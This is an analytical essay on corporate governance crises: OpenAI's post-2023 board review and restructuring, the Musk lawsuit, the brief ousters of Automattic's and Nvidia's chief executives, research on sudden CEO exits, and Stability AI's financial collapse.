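On 8 December 2023 a special committee of the new board, led by Taylor and Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dismissal. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. They looked into the complaints the old board had received and others they found themselves. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary a few paragraphs long. It mentions several briefings to the committee but no written report, and it describes none of the individual complaints. Journalists such as Tong and Tiwary (2024) had to report the findings as OpenAI described them.

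WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors had acted hastily, without warning the people whose support they would need, making a full inquiry, or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's testimony two years later is consistent with most of this.

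The summary is much less clear on whether Altman had misled the directors. It cites a "breakdown in trust" and says that the board's announcement, which charged that Altman had not been consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the board's decision and reasons. This shows that the directors believed the charge but doesn't establish whether it was true.

WilmerHale also concluded that concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances had not led to the dismissal. This is hard to reconcile with the later account that Toner caught Altman misstating which changes to GPT-4 a safety committee had approved. When directors stop trusting what a chief executive tells them about safety, the problem can be described as one of trust or of safety, and the choice is partly a matter of labelling.

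The special committee was also in a weak position to reach any other verdict. If it had decided that Altman must go, it would have faced the same staff and supplier that had defeated the previous board a few months earlier.

### Altman's return and the new directors

Altman rejoined the board on 8 March 2024, the day the summary came out. Three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, who then ran the grocery delivery company Instacart. The board also adopted new governance guidelines and a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline.

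Three more directors joined over the following year: Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had run the National Security Agency; Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning; and Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor. Simo later left the board to become an OpenAI executive, and Summers resigned in November 2025. In mid-2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed the eight remaining directors: Taylor, D'Angelo, Desmond-Hellmann, Kolter, Nakasone, Ogunlesi, Seligman and Altman.

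Altman is the only executive among the eight directors, whereas three of the six directors in November 2023 worked at OpenAI. In principle he is easier to outvote than he was then, but D'Angelo is the only one of them who has voted to dismiss him.

### The first plan, and why it failed

OpenAI needed far more money than its 2019 structure could easily attract. It raised about $6.6 billion in 2024 at a valuation of $157 billion (Daiwa Institute of Research, 2026). A 2025 round led by the Japanese group SoftBank eventually reached $41 billion. OpenAI wanted to replace investors' capped returns with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider interests besides its shareholders'. The first version of the plan would also have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business.

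The plan faced two obstacles, the attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. Both supervise charities on the public's behalf. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), she opened a review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan, and hired her own lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to analyse it.

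After pressure from Jennings and her Californian colleague Rob Bonta, OpenAI backed down. In May 2025 it wrote to Bonta's office that the nonprofit would "remain in control of the OpenAI enterprise" (OpenAI, 2025). Negotiations over the terms continued until October.

OpenAI was again negotiating against a deadline, though with much more time than before. Sherwood News reported that OpenAI could have lost $20 billion from SoftBank if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025. It also needed the consent of Microsoft, which had approval rights over changes to the structure. The Decoder reported that Microsoft also had a claim to roughly 49% of the profits. Jennings, Bonta and Microsoft could each hold up the deal, and each received concessions for allowing it to proceed.

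### The recapitalisation of October 2025

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, and its for-profit arm became OpenAI Group PBC. Everyone with a financial claim on the business now held ordinary shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's. The Foundation also received special Class N shares, which give it control however small its financial stake becomes.

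According to a memorandum that OpenAI signed (California Attorney General, 2025), Class N gives the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors, as well as the power to remove them. Because "sole" applies only to appointment, someone else might also be able to remove a director, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement.

OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission or governance guidelines, to sell the company or a material part of it, or to issue more Class N shares. It needs the same approval to create other shares that vote on directors, except for certain shares issued in acquisitions. The Foundation can give up its Class N shares only if its own board decides to.

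The Foundation has another veto through its Safety and Security Committee, which Kolter chairs. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member, and made it independent of management that September. It oversees safety and security practices for developing and releasing models, and it can halt a release even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. A contract between the Foundation and OpenAI Group is to give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions in this area. Kolter cannot sit on OpenAI Group's board, but he can attend all its meetings and gets the same information as its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

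The attorneys general kept some oversight of OpenAI. Jennings gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. Senior people from OpenAI Group must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation board committee twice a year. The Foundation must also give Bonta's office 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move out of California. An incomplete notice doesn't count, and one that arrives on a weekend counts from the next business day. OpenAI can therefore no longer agree to a merger over a weekend without breaking its commitment to the state. But California's notice rule doesn't cover dismissing a chief executive or replacing directors, so it would not have applied to the settlement of November 2023.

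### Who owns OpenAI now

At closing, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft roughly 27%, and employees and other investors 47%. In March 2026, OpenAI secured another $122 billion at a valuation of about $852 billion, including the new money. If all the new money bought new shares, the buyers received about 14% of the company, and existing stakes shrank by about a seventh.

| | October 2025 | After the March 2026 round (approximate) |
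|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% | 23% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 22% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 55% |

The figures in the right-hand column are calculated on the assumption that neither Microsoft nor the Foundation bought shares in that round. OpenAI's lawyers told the jury in May 2026 that the Foundation's stake was worth roughly $200 billion, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. That would be a little over 23% of $852 billion, which fits the calculation. CentrumXP, citing Microsoft's accounts for fiscal 2026, reported that Microsoft still held 27%, but it also valued the stake at $135 billion. Both figures are from October 2025, and a 27% stake at the $852 billion valuation would be worth about $230 billion.

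Microsoft benefited from the deal even though its share is shrinking. It kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until someone verifies that OpenAI has built artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. Fortune (2025) also reported that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In return, Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, and another contract change in April 2026 let OpenAI work with Amazon. OpenAI now has the alternative source of compute that its board lacked in 2023.

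The Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with shares and share rights worth about $167 billion on paper, according to a tax filing described in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The share rights account for $26.8 billion of that and come from a warrant that gives the Foundation extra shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

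Some critics thought the Foundation should have got more. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who argued that a fair exchange would have left it with over half the company. The form of the Foundation's wealth may be a bigger problem than the amount. In 2023 Toner could tell executives that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Now nearly everything the Foundation owns would be worth far less if OpenAI Group failed, including the assets it needs to fund the $25 billion of philanthropy that *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced. The Foundation's safety committee is not allowed to take this into account, but the directors will still be aware of it.

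The two boards also have nearly the same members. At closing, everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's, and OpenAI promised that within a year one more director would serve only on the Foundation's. OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance", but it also means that the Foundation's directors mostly supervise themselves. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", since there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit board's firing of CEO Sam Altman in 2023 is weak evidence against his claim, because it was reversed after five days.

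### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk asked a court to undo much of this. He sued in 2024, bringing 26 claims. His main allegation was that Altman and Brockman had taken $38 million from him as donations to a charity and enriched themselves. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2026), four claims against it were still set for trial in April 2026: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. Microsoft faced a claim of aiding the breach of trust.

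In January Musk, who said he was defending the nonprofit, had asked for it to pay him more than $100 billion. Three weeks before the trial, he asked instead that any money go to the nonprofit. He also wanted the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove both Altman and Brockman as officers, unwind the recapitalisation, and monitor OpenAI's future product releases and fundraising. OpenAI called this an ambush.

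OpenAI also argued that Musk had no right to ask for Altman's removal. It said that under California law, only a fellow director, a minimum number of members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a charity's director, and that Musk was a former donor and former director. The court had already dismissed claims he brought on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. If OpenAI is right, almost no one outside the board except an attorney general can ask a court to remove its directors.

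On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-member advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, so it did not reach the allegations themselves (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). He has a point, since no court has decided whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust, but his chances look poor. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge considered the timing a question of fact and thought substantial evidence supported the jury's answer, and appeal courts rarely overturn such findings.

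In a separate suit, Musk's companies accuse OpenAI of conspiring with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market. The case goes to a Texas jury in March 2027, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), but does not concern who controls the nonprofit.

Three weeks after the verdict, OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing but had not settled on a date (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). As long as the Foundation keeps its Class N shares, people who buy OpenAI stock will have no say in appointing the company's directors.

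### Did the crisis hand control to Altman and the investors?

Altman largely kept control of OpenAI after the crisis, though his power is informal. The board unanimously backed his leadership in March 2024 and unanimously approved the recapitalisation. Three of the four directors who dismissed him are gone. He has only one of eight board votes, and Transformer reported that he was not taking shares in the new company, so neither votes nor ownership explains his position. He probably holds it because every director knows what happened when the board dismissed him in 2023.

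The investors gained less control than one might expect from the amount they invested. They now have ordinary shares and, in Microsoft's case, valuable contracts. Yet Microsoft no longer has a board observer, and it is now one of several suppliers rather than the exclusive one. Investors can still refuse to fund the next round, but they had that power before the crisis, and Thrive used it within hours of the dismissal.

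A more favourable reading is that the crisis gave OpenAI a better board and its first serious legal supervision. The board is more experienced, with people who have run large organisations and do not work for Altman. It might well handle a dismissal more competently. But it has not openly opposed him on anything important, and outsiders cannot tell whether the directors agree with him or doubt that they could win.

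OpenAI is under real legal supervision, but the crisis did not directly produce it. California's attorney general already had authority over charities that operate in the state. In 2025 he gained specific promises from OpenAI that he can ask a San Francisco court to enforce. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review almost a year after Altman's dismissal, in response to the plan to convert OpenAI.

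The restructuring plan had more than one cause. According to a report carried by KTLA, Altman's dismissal and return "kicked off" the restructuring. But OpenAI had already reorganised itself for investors in 2019, and a company raising tens of billions of dollars a year would have come under pressure to offer ordinary shares whoever sat on its board. The switch to ordinary shares and the shrinking of the early owners' stakes would most likely have happened without the crisis.

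The attempt to end the nonprofit's oversight is different, because OpenAI could raise money without ending it. Investors committed $122 billion in March 2026 to a company that the Foundation still controlled. Some of them may have wanted the nonprofit gone anyway, but the November 2023 crisis gave Altman and the investors a vivid reason to want this. If that is why they tried, the crisis led indirectly to outside supervision, by prompting a plan so sweeping that two attorneys general stepped in to stop it.

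## Automattic and Nvidia, 2026: chief executives who left and returned within days

Two more technology chief executives left and returned within days in the autumn of 2026, after Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 had seemed like a freak event. In September the board of Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, put its founder Matt Mullenweg on leave, and 33 hours later he was running the company again. In November Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, and the board reinstated him eleven days after announcing his departure. Neither company is an AI lab, but each had a long-serving founder and a board with the legal right to choose the chief executive.

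### Automattic's 33 hours

WordPress is free software that runs more than 40% of the web. Mullenweg created it with Mike Little in 2003 and founded Automattic in 2005 to build businesses on top of it. The fullest account of the events at Automattic is Roytburg (2026), *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg*.

On Wednesday 9 September the board voted to put Mullenweg on paid leave and made the chief financial officer, Mark Davies, interim CEO. Mullenweg told the staff in a Slack message that 404 Media's *Automattic CEO Matt Mullenweg Put on 'Leave of Absence'* made public. He wrote that he had voted against the leave and that Davies had "conspired" with three directors, Ann Dunwoody, Toni Schneider and Sue Decker. According to Techstrong.it, he also complained that he received the resolution 50 minutes before the meeting and that the directors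 refused him time to have a lawyer review it.

These directors had long ties to Automattic. Schneider had run the company from 2006 to 2014. Dunwoody, a retired four-star general, had been a director since 2018, according to Automattic's *Board of Directors* page. Roytburg reports that most of the board had mentored Mullenweg for years.

None of them has publicly explained the vote. One possible reason is a lawsuit by WP Engine, a rival company that hosts WordPress sites. In September 2024 Mullenweg publicly attacked WP Engine and restricted its access to WordPress.org, where users get the software and its add-ons. The company sued him and Automattic the next month, accusing them of attempted extortion. Roytburg attributes the departure of 159 employees to the dispute. Six weeks before the board's vote, WP Engine asked the court to penalise both defendants for allegedly failing to preserve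 messages. Automattic denied the allegation. Directors could reasonably have worried about a chief executive in that position, but no one has confirmed that this was why they acted. In October the judge said he was leaning towards refusing WP Engine's request for penalties.

After the vote, a company spokesperson said that Davies had the board's full confidence, and Davies told staff that Mullenweg would remain a director. Mullenweg also continued to lead the WordPress project, which is separate from the company. But by Saturday, within three days of the first statement, the spokesperson was saying that Mullenweg was chairman and chief executive "with full support of the board" (Dina, 2026, *Automattic says Mullenweg is CEO again after three days*).

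All three directors who had opposed Mullenweg left. Dina (2026), in *Automattic names a new board after failed attempt to oust Mullenweg*, reported that Schneider and Decker resigned and that Mullenweg removed Dunwoody. Davies and the chief legal officer also lost their jobs. Later that month Mullenweg named four new directors: the novelist Hugh Howey, the author Amy Chan, and Henry Khachatryan and Krutal Desai, who had co-founded a social app that shut down after investigations found that nearly all its users were bots. The new directors may prove independent, but they owe their seats to the person they supervise, and they know that the directors who opposed him are gone.

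### Which rights brought Mullenweg back?

Mullenweg has declined to say how he reversed the vote, and Automattic has published no document that would settle the question. The most likely explanation is that he controlled most of the shareholders' votes.

Mullenweg announced on his blog, ma.tt (2021), that Automattic had raised $288 million from investors including BlackRock. He added that this round, "like all funding since 2011", came with a proxy, which authorised him to vote the new shares on their owners' behalf. According to Dina, Mullenweg said in 2024 that he controlled 84% of the votes.

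If Mullenweg still controlled those votes in September 2026, he could have used them to return. Automattic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law normally lets the holders of a majority of votes remove directors without giving a reason. Unless the company's charter forbids it, they can do so by written consent, without calling a meeting. Mullenweg could have signed a consent removing one or more directors and then filled the empty seats. The new board could have ended his leave and dismissed the interim CEO. With the papers ready, all of this takes an afternoon. Because it requires only a bare majority, he could have done it even if investors holding a third of all votes had withdrawn their proxies.

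Dunwoody's exit is the best clue that something like this happened. In an ordinary Delaware company, shareholders can remove a director, but the other directors usually can't. If Mullenweg did remove her, as Dina reported, he almost certainly used shareholder votes or an agreement that gave him an equivalent right. The two resignations are also consistent with this, since a director who is sure to lose a vote has little reason to wait for it.

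Other evidence is harder to reconcile with the proxy explanation. Techstrong.it points out that Automattic has not disclosed whether the proxies are still in force. A person familiar with BlackRock's investment told Roytburg that they had learned of the board's move from the news, and said of Mullenweg, "I don't understand how he basically reinstated himself". BlackRock invested in the 2021 round, so it should have known about the proxy. Perhaps this person had not read the 2021 contract, or the terms had since changed. Their account at least suggests that Mullenweg did not win by canvassing his investors over those 33 hours.

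Even the size of the board is uncertain. Roytburg says it had six members, but Automattic's website listed four, including Mullenweg. If there were six, Mullenweg might have persuaded directors whose names are not public. If there were only four, the two resignations would have left him and Dunwoody with one vote each, and he would have needed her agreement or the shareholders' votes to go further.

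If Mullenweg did control 84% of the votes, it is puzzling that the directors tried at all. They may have believed that the proxies had lapsed, or that he would accept being put on leave by people he had known for years. They may also have wanted to record their objection while the company was in court. Unlike OpenAI's directors, who had the highest legal authority in the company and lost to people who had none, Automattic's directors probably lost to someone with more formal authority than they had, because a shareholder who can replace the board at will decides how long it keeps its powers.

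### Nvidia's board says no

Although Huang had led Nvidia for 33 years, he could not have done what Mullenweg apparently did, because he owned less than 4% of the company's shares and each share carries one vote.

Huang resigned after admitting to an affair. According to press reports, US intelligence suspected the woman of being a Chinese asset, but the attorney general said that the Justice Department had reached no conclusion about her. Nvidia had already announced an independent investigation on Sunday 8 November, and two days later it said that its independent directors had hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney, and his law firm to run it. The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to a regulatory filing that *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'* (Kanchwala, 2026) cites.

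When Nvidia announced the resignation on 12 November, it named Colette Kress, its chief financial officer since 2013, as interim chief executive. Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the company's first chair, and the board began searching inside and outside the company for a permanent chief executive. Jones and Kress both wrote to staff, and Kress called a company meeting for the following week.

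Nvidia's board had outside lawyers working before Huang left, chose an interim CEO whom investors already knew, and obtained his resignation rather than forcing a contested dismissal. OpenAI's directors had failed to do much of this in 2023, yet Nvidia's board still reversed its decision in less than two weeks.

Nvidia's shares had begun to fall before Huang left. According to Kanchwala, the company lost more than $300 billion in market value between the previous Friday and 12 November, when the shares dropped a further 11% in early trading. Huang then posted a message saying he would be "honored" to return if the company asked. The board replied that it did not intend to reinstate him, and Jones said the same on 17 November, when Nvidia reported its quarterly results. At about the same time, Nvidia created a permanent board committee to oversee national security and export controls, which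 suggests that the directors expected a long period of repair.

### The campaign to bring Huang back

Investors kept selling that week, and the fall spread to other AI companies. Nvidia's shares rose 33% to $165.57 when trading opened on Monday 23 November, just after Huang's return became public (Huamani and Madhani, 2026, *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*). The previous close must therefore have been about $124, or 48% below October's record of $239.24. Huang's departure may not have caused all of that fall, but the rebound shows that it caused a good part of it. With roughly 24 billion shares in issue, the rebound added about $1 trillion to the company's value in a morning.

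Meanwhile, supporters had started an online petition, and current and former Nvidia employees, investors and others in Silicon Valley signed it, including Elon Musk. The venture capitalist Paul Graham wrote on the Friday that everyone in tech thought the board had made "a huge mistake", and that its members were not in tech. The second claim was unfair to at least Jones, who once ran Synopsys, a maker of chip-design software. Huang's supporters in the industry also had their own interests at stake. Nvidia has invested in many of the companies that buy its chips, and *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some investors feared for those companies if he stayed away.

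Unlike the staff letter at OpenAI, the petition did not come with a job offer from a rival. Nothing in the coverage suggests that Nvidia was about to lose most of its engineers. The signatures showed the board whom employees wanted, but did not by themselves threaten the company's survival.

President Donald Trump was a much more powerful supporter. The Free Press Journal, which published Kanchwala's article, also carried a report that Trump had urged Huang to fight for his job before Huang resigned. On Sunday 22 November, Trump spoke to Huang about returning and called for his reinstatement. The next day he took credit for Huang's return, telling CNBC, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." He would not say whether he had called into the board meeting, but said he had basically been "represented" there.

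The board's account is narrower. Nvidia said that the directors had voted unanimously after several discussions with Huang, which left them satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead. It said they had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government" and were confident that his return posed no national security risk. The announcement of 12 November had praised Huang and given no reason for his departure, but the later reference to candour implies that the directors had doubted whether he had told them everything.

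### Which pressure changed the board's mind?

Nvidia had already lost hundreds of billions of dollars in value when Jones ruled out Huang's return on 17 November, so the first falls in the share price had evidently not been enough to persuade the board. In the next six days the shares fell further, more people called for Huang's return, and the government told the directors that it had no security objection. Because these events happened so close together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed to his return.

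The government's assurance was probably the main reason the board gave way when it did. Jones and his colleagues had treated the affair as a security problem, and they could not judge from a petition or a share price whether Huang was a risk. Only the government could settle that, and once it had, the directors lost their best reason for holding out. They also had to consider the consequences of refusing. Nvidia needs US export licences to sell advanced chips in some foreign markets. No one has reported that Trump threatened to withhold them, but the directors could have had them in mind without his mentioning them.

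The 48% fall in the share price probably explains why the board considered a return at all. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit directors, those of an ordinary listed company are supposed to care about its shareholders, so a fall that large is a legitimate reason to reconsider. The directors could legally have kept Kress and continued their search, so the analyst Dan Ives overstated the case when he told Nolan that the board "knew it had no choice". But the directors would have had to explain to shareholders why they were turning down an easy way to recover much of the loss.

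The assurance is weak evidence about the risk. It came from an administration whose president is close to Huang and had publicly demanded the result. At the time, the Justice Department was criminally investigating possible export violations by a Singapore cloud company, and Nolan cites a Wall Street Journal report that the US securities regulator had opened a civil inquiry into Nvidia's disclosures. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, said the rush to reinstate Huang showed why Congress had to act. Huang was due to face questions from three House committees the following week.

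In return for changing course, Nvidia's directors got closer supervision of Huang than he had worked under for most of 33 years. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’* that Jones stayed on as chair and that a committee of independent directors would finish the investigation. The company also began looking for a chief compliance officer, who will report to a board committee as well as to Huang. The investigation is the weak point, because the full board unanimously declared itself satisfied with Huang before the investigators had finished. If they find something serious, the directors will have to go back on their vote. OpenAI's special committee had a similar problem when it reviewed Altman's dismissal after he had returned.

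### A founder's votes compared with outside pressure

| | Automattic | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| How he left | Board put him on leave over his objection | Resigned during a board investigation |
| How long he was away | 33 hours | 12 days |
| What apparently brought him back | Control of shareholder votes | Share price, industry support and the US president |
| The board afterwards | All three opponents gone | Chair stayed |
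| The interim CEO afterwards | Lost his job | Went back to being chief financial officer |
| Known conditions | None | Investigation, oversight committee and compliance officer |

A chief executive who controls the votes can return faster than one who relies on pressure, and the board has less to bargain with. A founder who can replace the directors doesn't have to persuade anyone, which would also explain why Automattic could say so little. Huang's supporters had to make their case in public, and he returned to the same directors who had refused him. Because he needed their agreement, they could attach conditions.

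A founder's votes are also much easier to anticipate than the reactions of investors or a president. Automattic's directors could have asked a lawyer beforehand which proxies were valid and what Mullenweg could do with them. Nvidia's directors could guess that the shares would fall, but not that they would lose nearly half their value or that the president would back Huang. At a lab whose founders have special voting rights, as Anthropic's do, the board can at least find out in advance which of its decisions those founders could reverse.

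A founder with the votes to stay in charge may still resign. Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of the taxi company Uber, held shares with extra votes and had the right to fill several board seats when five large investors demanded his resignation in June 2017. He resigned within a day and never returned as chief executive. Uber needed the goodwill those investors were threatening to withhold, and Kalanick had few allies left who could replace it.

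Becoming interim CEO can put an executive's own job at risk. Davies and Kress were both chief financial officers who took the role at short notice. Davies replaced a founder who was still a director and openly opposed him, and he was out of the company within days. Kress took over after a resignation and kept her old post. An executive asked by a lab's board to replace a founder will probably consider who could retaliate before agreeing, which makes Murati's reluctance to defend OpenAI's board in public easier to understand.

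### What researchers have found about sudden exits

Three famous returns are weak evidence of what usually happens when a chief executive leaves without warning. Researchers have larger samples, though mostly of ordinary listed companies. Companies tend to change leaders when they are already in trouble, so poor results after a departure may have nothing to do with the departure. Departures caused by death or illness are useful to study because they happen at good and bad companies alike.

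Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell, in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs* (2017), studied how share prices reacted to 240 unexpected deaths of chief executives at US listed companies between 1950 and 2009. The reactions, whether up or down, grew markedly larger over that period. This shows that investors came to think chief executives matter more, but it doesn't establish whether they were right.

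*Do CEOs Matter?* (2020), by Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon, comes closer to answering the second question. They used Danish records to study how companies performed while the chief executive was in hospital. The same person was in charge before and after, so the comparison doesn't confuse the leader's effect with the kind of company that hires such a leader. Profitability and investment fell, and the effect was larger in growing companies and in industries that depend on skilled people. The researchers found no similar effect when other senior executives were in hospital. AI labs are also growing and depend on skilled people, although most Danish companies are far smaller.

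The evidence on founders conflicts. In *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (2013), Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large, lasting damage to their companies, especially when the founder was highly skilled. But in *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (1985), Bruce Johnson, Robert Magee and colleagues found that share prices tended to rise when the founder of a US listed company died. Both findings may be right, because a young company loses someone who knows how everything works, while an older one sometimes loses a founder the board could not remove. Nvidia's 33% jump suggests that investors saw Huang as clearly the first kind of founder, but they also learned that morning that the government had no objection to him and that the public fight was over.

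#### Interim leaders and delay

Gary Ballinger and Jeremy Marcel compared successions with and without an interim CEO in *The Use of an Interim CEO During Succession Episodes and Firm Performance* (2010). Companies that used an interim CEO performed worse and had a higher long-term risk of failure. The damage was greatest when the interim was someone other than the chair of the board. A lack of authority would explain this, since a chair already has some and a promoted executive, such as Murati, Davies or Kress, has to rely on someone else's.

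Selection bias is a serious problem in measuring the effect of interim CEOs. A board appoints an interim when it has no permanent successor ready, which is more likely if the exit was a surprise, the directors disagree or good candidates don't want the job. Any of these could hurt the company whoever is in charge. Researchers can adjust for past profits and company size, but they cannot see what the directors knew. The crisis, rather than the interim CEO, therefore probably caused some of the harm that Ballinger and Marcel measured.

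Interim CEOs also have their own ambitions. In *Passing Probation* (2015), Guoli Chen, Shuqing Luo and colleagues found that interim CEOs tended to use accounting choices to raise reported profits, and that those who did were more likely to get the job permanently. Accounts matter less in a lab crisis that lasts days. A similar temptation for interim CEOs there would be to side with whoever looks likely to win, which may not be the board that appointed them.

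In *Deaths of CEOs* (2006), Bruce Behn, David Dawley and colleagues studied companies whose chief executives had died in office. The longer a company took to name a successor, the worse it performed afterwards. The delay itself may not be what hurt performance, because companies that are already struggling, or whose directors are divided, will take longer to agree on a name. The result is still more convincing than a comparison of all slow and fast successions, because deaths are largely a matter of chance and so the vacancy itself was not a sign of trouble.

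Succession planning seems to help. Dragana Cvijanović, Nickolay Gantchev and Rachel Li found in *CEO Succession Roulette* (2023) that a change of chief executive caused less uncertainty among investors at companies with a succession plan. Well-run companies are more likely to have such plans, so the plans may explain only part of the difference. A plan for an ordinary retirement also differs from a plan to replace a founder who does not want to go.

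#### Chief executives who come back

*Boomerang CEOs* (2020), by Christopher Bingham, Bradley Hendricks and colleagues, examined 6,429 chief executives of large and medium-sized US listed companies between 1992 and 2017, including 167 who had come back for another term. Annual share performance under these returning leaders was on average 10.1% lower than under those in the job for the first time. The researchers suggest that returning leaders rely on what worked before, although the business has changed while they were away.

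There is good reason for caution about that comparison, because companies rehire a former chief executive from the board after extremely poor performance under the successor, as Rüdiger Fahlenbrach, Bernadette Minton and Carrie Pan showed in *Former CEO Directors* (2011). Someone who takes over in such circumstances may do worse than other leaders and still do better than anyone else would have done. The comparison is even less informative about Altman, Mullenweg and Huang, who were away for only days, too short a time for their industries to change or for a successor to fail.

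### How far the research applies to AI labs

The studies of deaths leave out what made these crises so difficult, because a chief executive who has died cannot recruit the staff, negotiate with the main supplier or call the president. Altman did the first two within a weekend, and Huang had the president's support. These studies therefore probably understate the harm of removing a popular founder who wants to stay, and may overstate it when the founder agrees to leave and helps the successor.

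Most of the studies also measure outcomes by profits or share prices, which can miss what a lab's board cares about. OpenAI's directors in 2023 had a first duty to safety, so a decision that halved the company's value could in principle have been right. A lab could also keep its revenue for months after losing the researchers it needs to build its next model, so early financial results would show little of the damage.

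The three returns have their own selection problem, because a chief executive who comes back within days is more likely to make headlines than one who leaves quietly. They show that a board's decision can be reversed, but not how often this happens. Some founders stay out, as Kalanick did, and there have been far too few sudden exits at AI labs to calculate a rate.

The finding about delay is probably the most useful of these to a lab. At OpenAI, each change of chief executive gave the staff another reason to doubt that the board knew what it was doing. Naming a successor in advance would shorten the delay, but no one has tested whether employees will follow that person while the founder is trying to hire them away.

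## When the money runs out: Stability AI, Inflection and FTX

Altman, Mullenweg and Huang returned within days to companies that investors were eager to own. A founder whose company can't pay its bills has much less to return to, and whoever puts in new money often chooses the successor. Two AI start-ups, Stability AI and Inflection, lost their chief executives within a week of each other in March 2024. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had invested $500 million in Anthropic, had collapsed sixteen months earlier.

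### Stability AI: new investors take over

Stability AI is the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Silicon Canals, it raised $101 million in 2022 at a valuation of $1 billion, in a round led by Coatue and Lightspeed. Data Center Dynamics' *Stability AI defaulted on payments to AWS, owed Google Cloud and CoreWeave* describes an internal forecast from October 2023, obtained by Forbes, that put the year's compute spending at $99 million, almost as much as that round had raised. Stability had underpaid Amazon by $1 million for July and did not plan to pay the $7 million bill for August when it came due. It also owed $1 million to Google Cloud and $600,000 to the data centre company CoreWeave.

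Forbes also reported that Amazon had threatened to shut down Stability's servers, which the company denied (SiliconANGLE, 2024). Even without an explicit threat, Stability's managers would have known that a cloud supplier they owed money could cut them off.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, resigned in March 2024 and left the board. *Stability AI’s Emad Mostaque is out following an investor mutiny* (Metz and Bergen, 2024) also describes a "staff exodus". Lightspeed had urged Stability to sell itself. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion creator Stability AI fights for survival amid financial turmoil*, citing Forbes, says that Mostaque resigned only after his backers united against him. He presented his departure as a decision to pursue decentralised AI.

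Mostaque wrote on X as he left that his shares carried a majority of the votes and full control of the board. If so, nobody could have voted him out. But like Kalanick at Uber, he needed the investors who wanted him gone, because they were the most likely source of new money.

Two executives, Shan Shan Wong and Christian Laforte, ran the company jointly for the next three months. They had little bargaining power because its finances were so weak. In the first quarter of 2024 it took in less than $5 million, lost more than $30 million and owed cloud providers nearly $100 million, according to The Decoder's *Stability AI gets new CEO and funding*.

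On 25 June 2024, a group of investors led by Sean Parker, the first president of Facebook, rescued Stability. The group included Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. CCStartup, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the new investors committed $80 million to "effectively take over" the company. Parker became chair of the board, and Prem Akkaraju, another of the investors, became chief executive. Dana Settle of the venture capital firm Greycroft, which had also invested, and Colin Bryant of Coatue took board seats.

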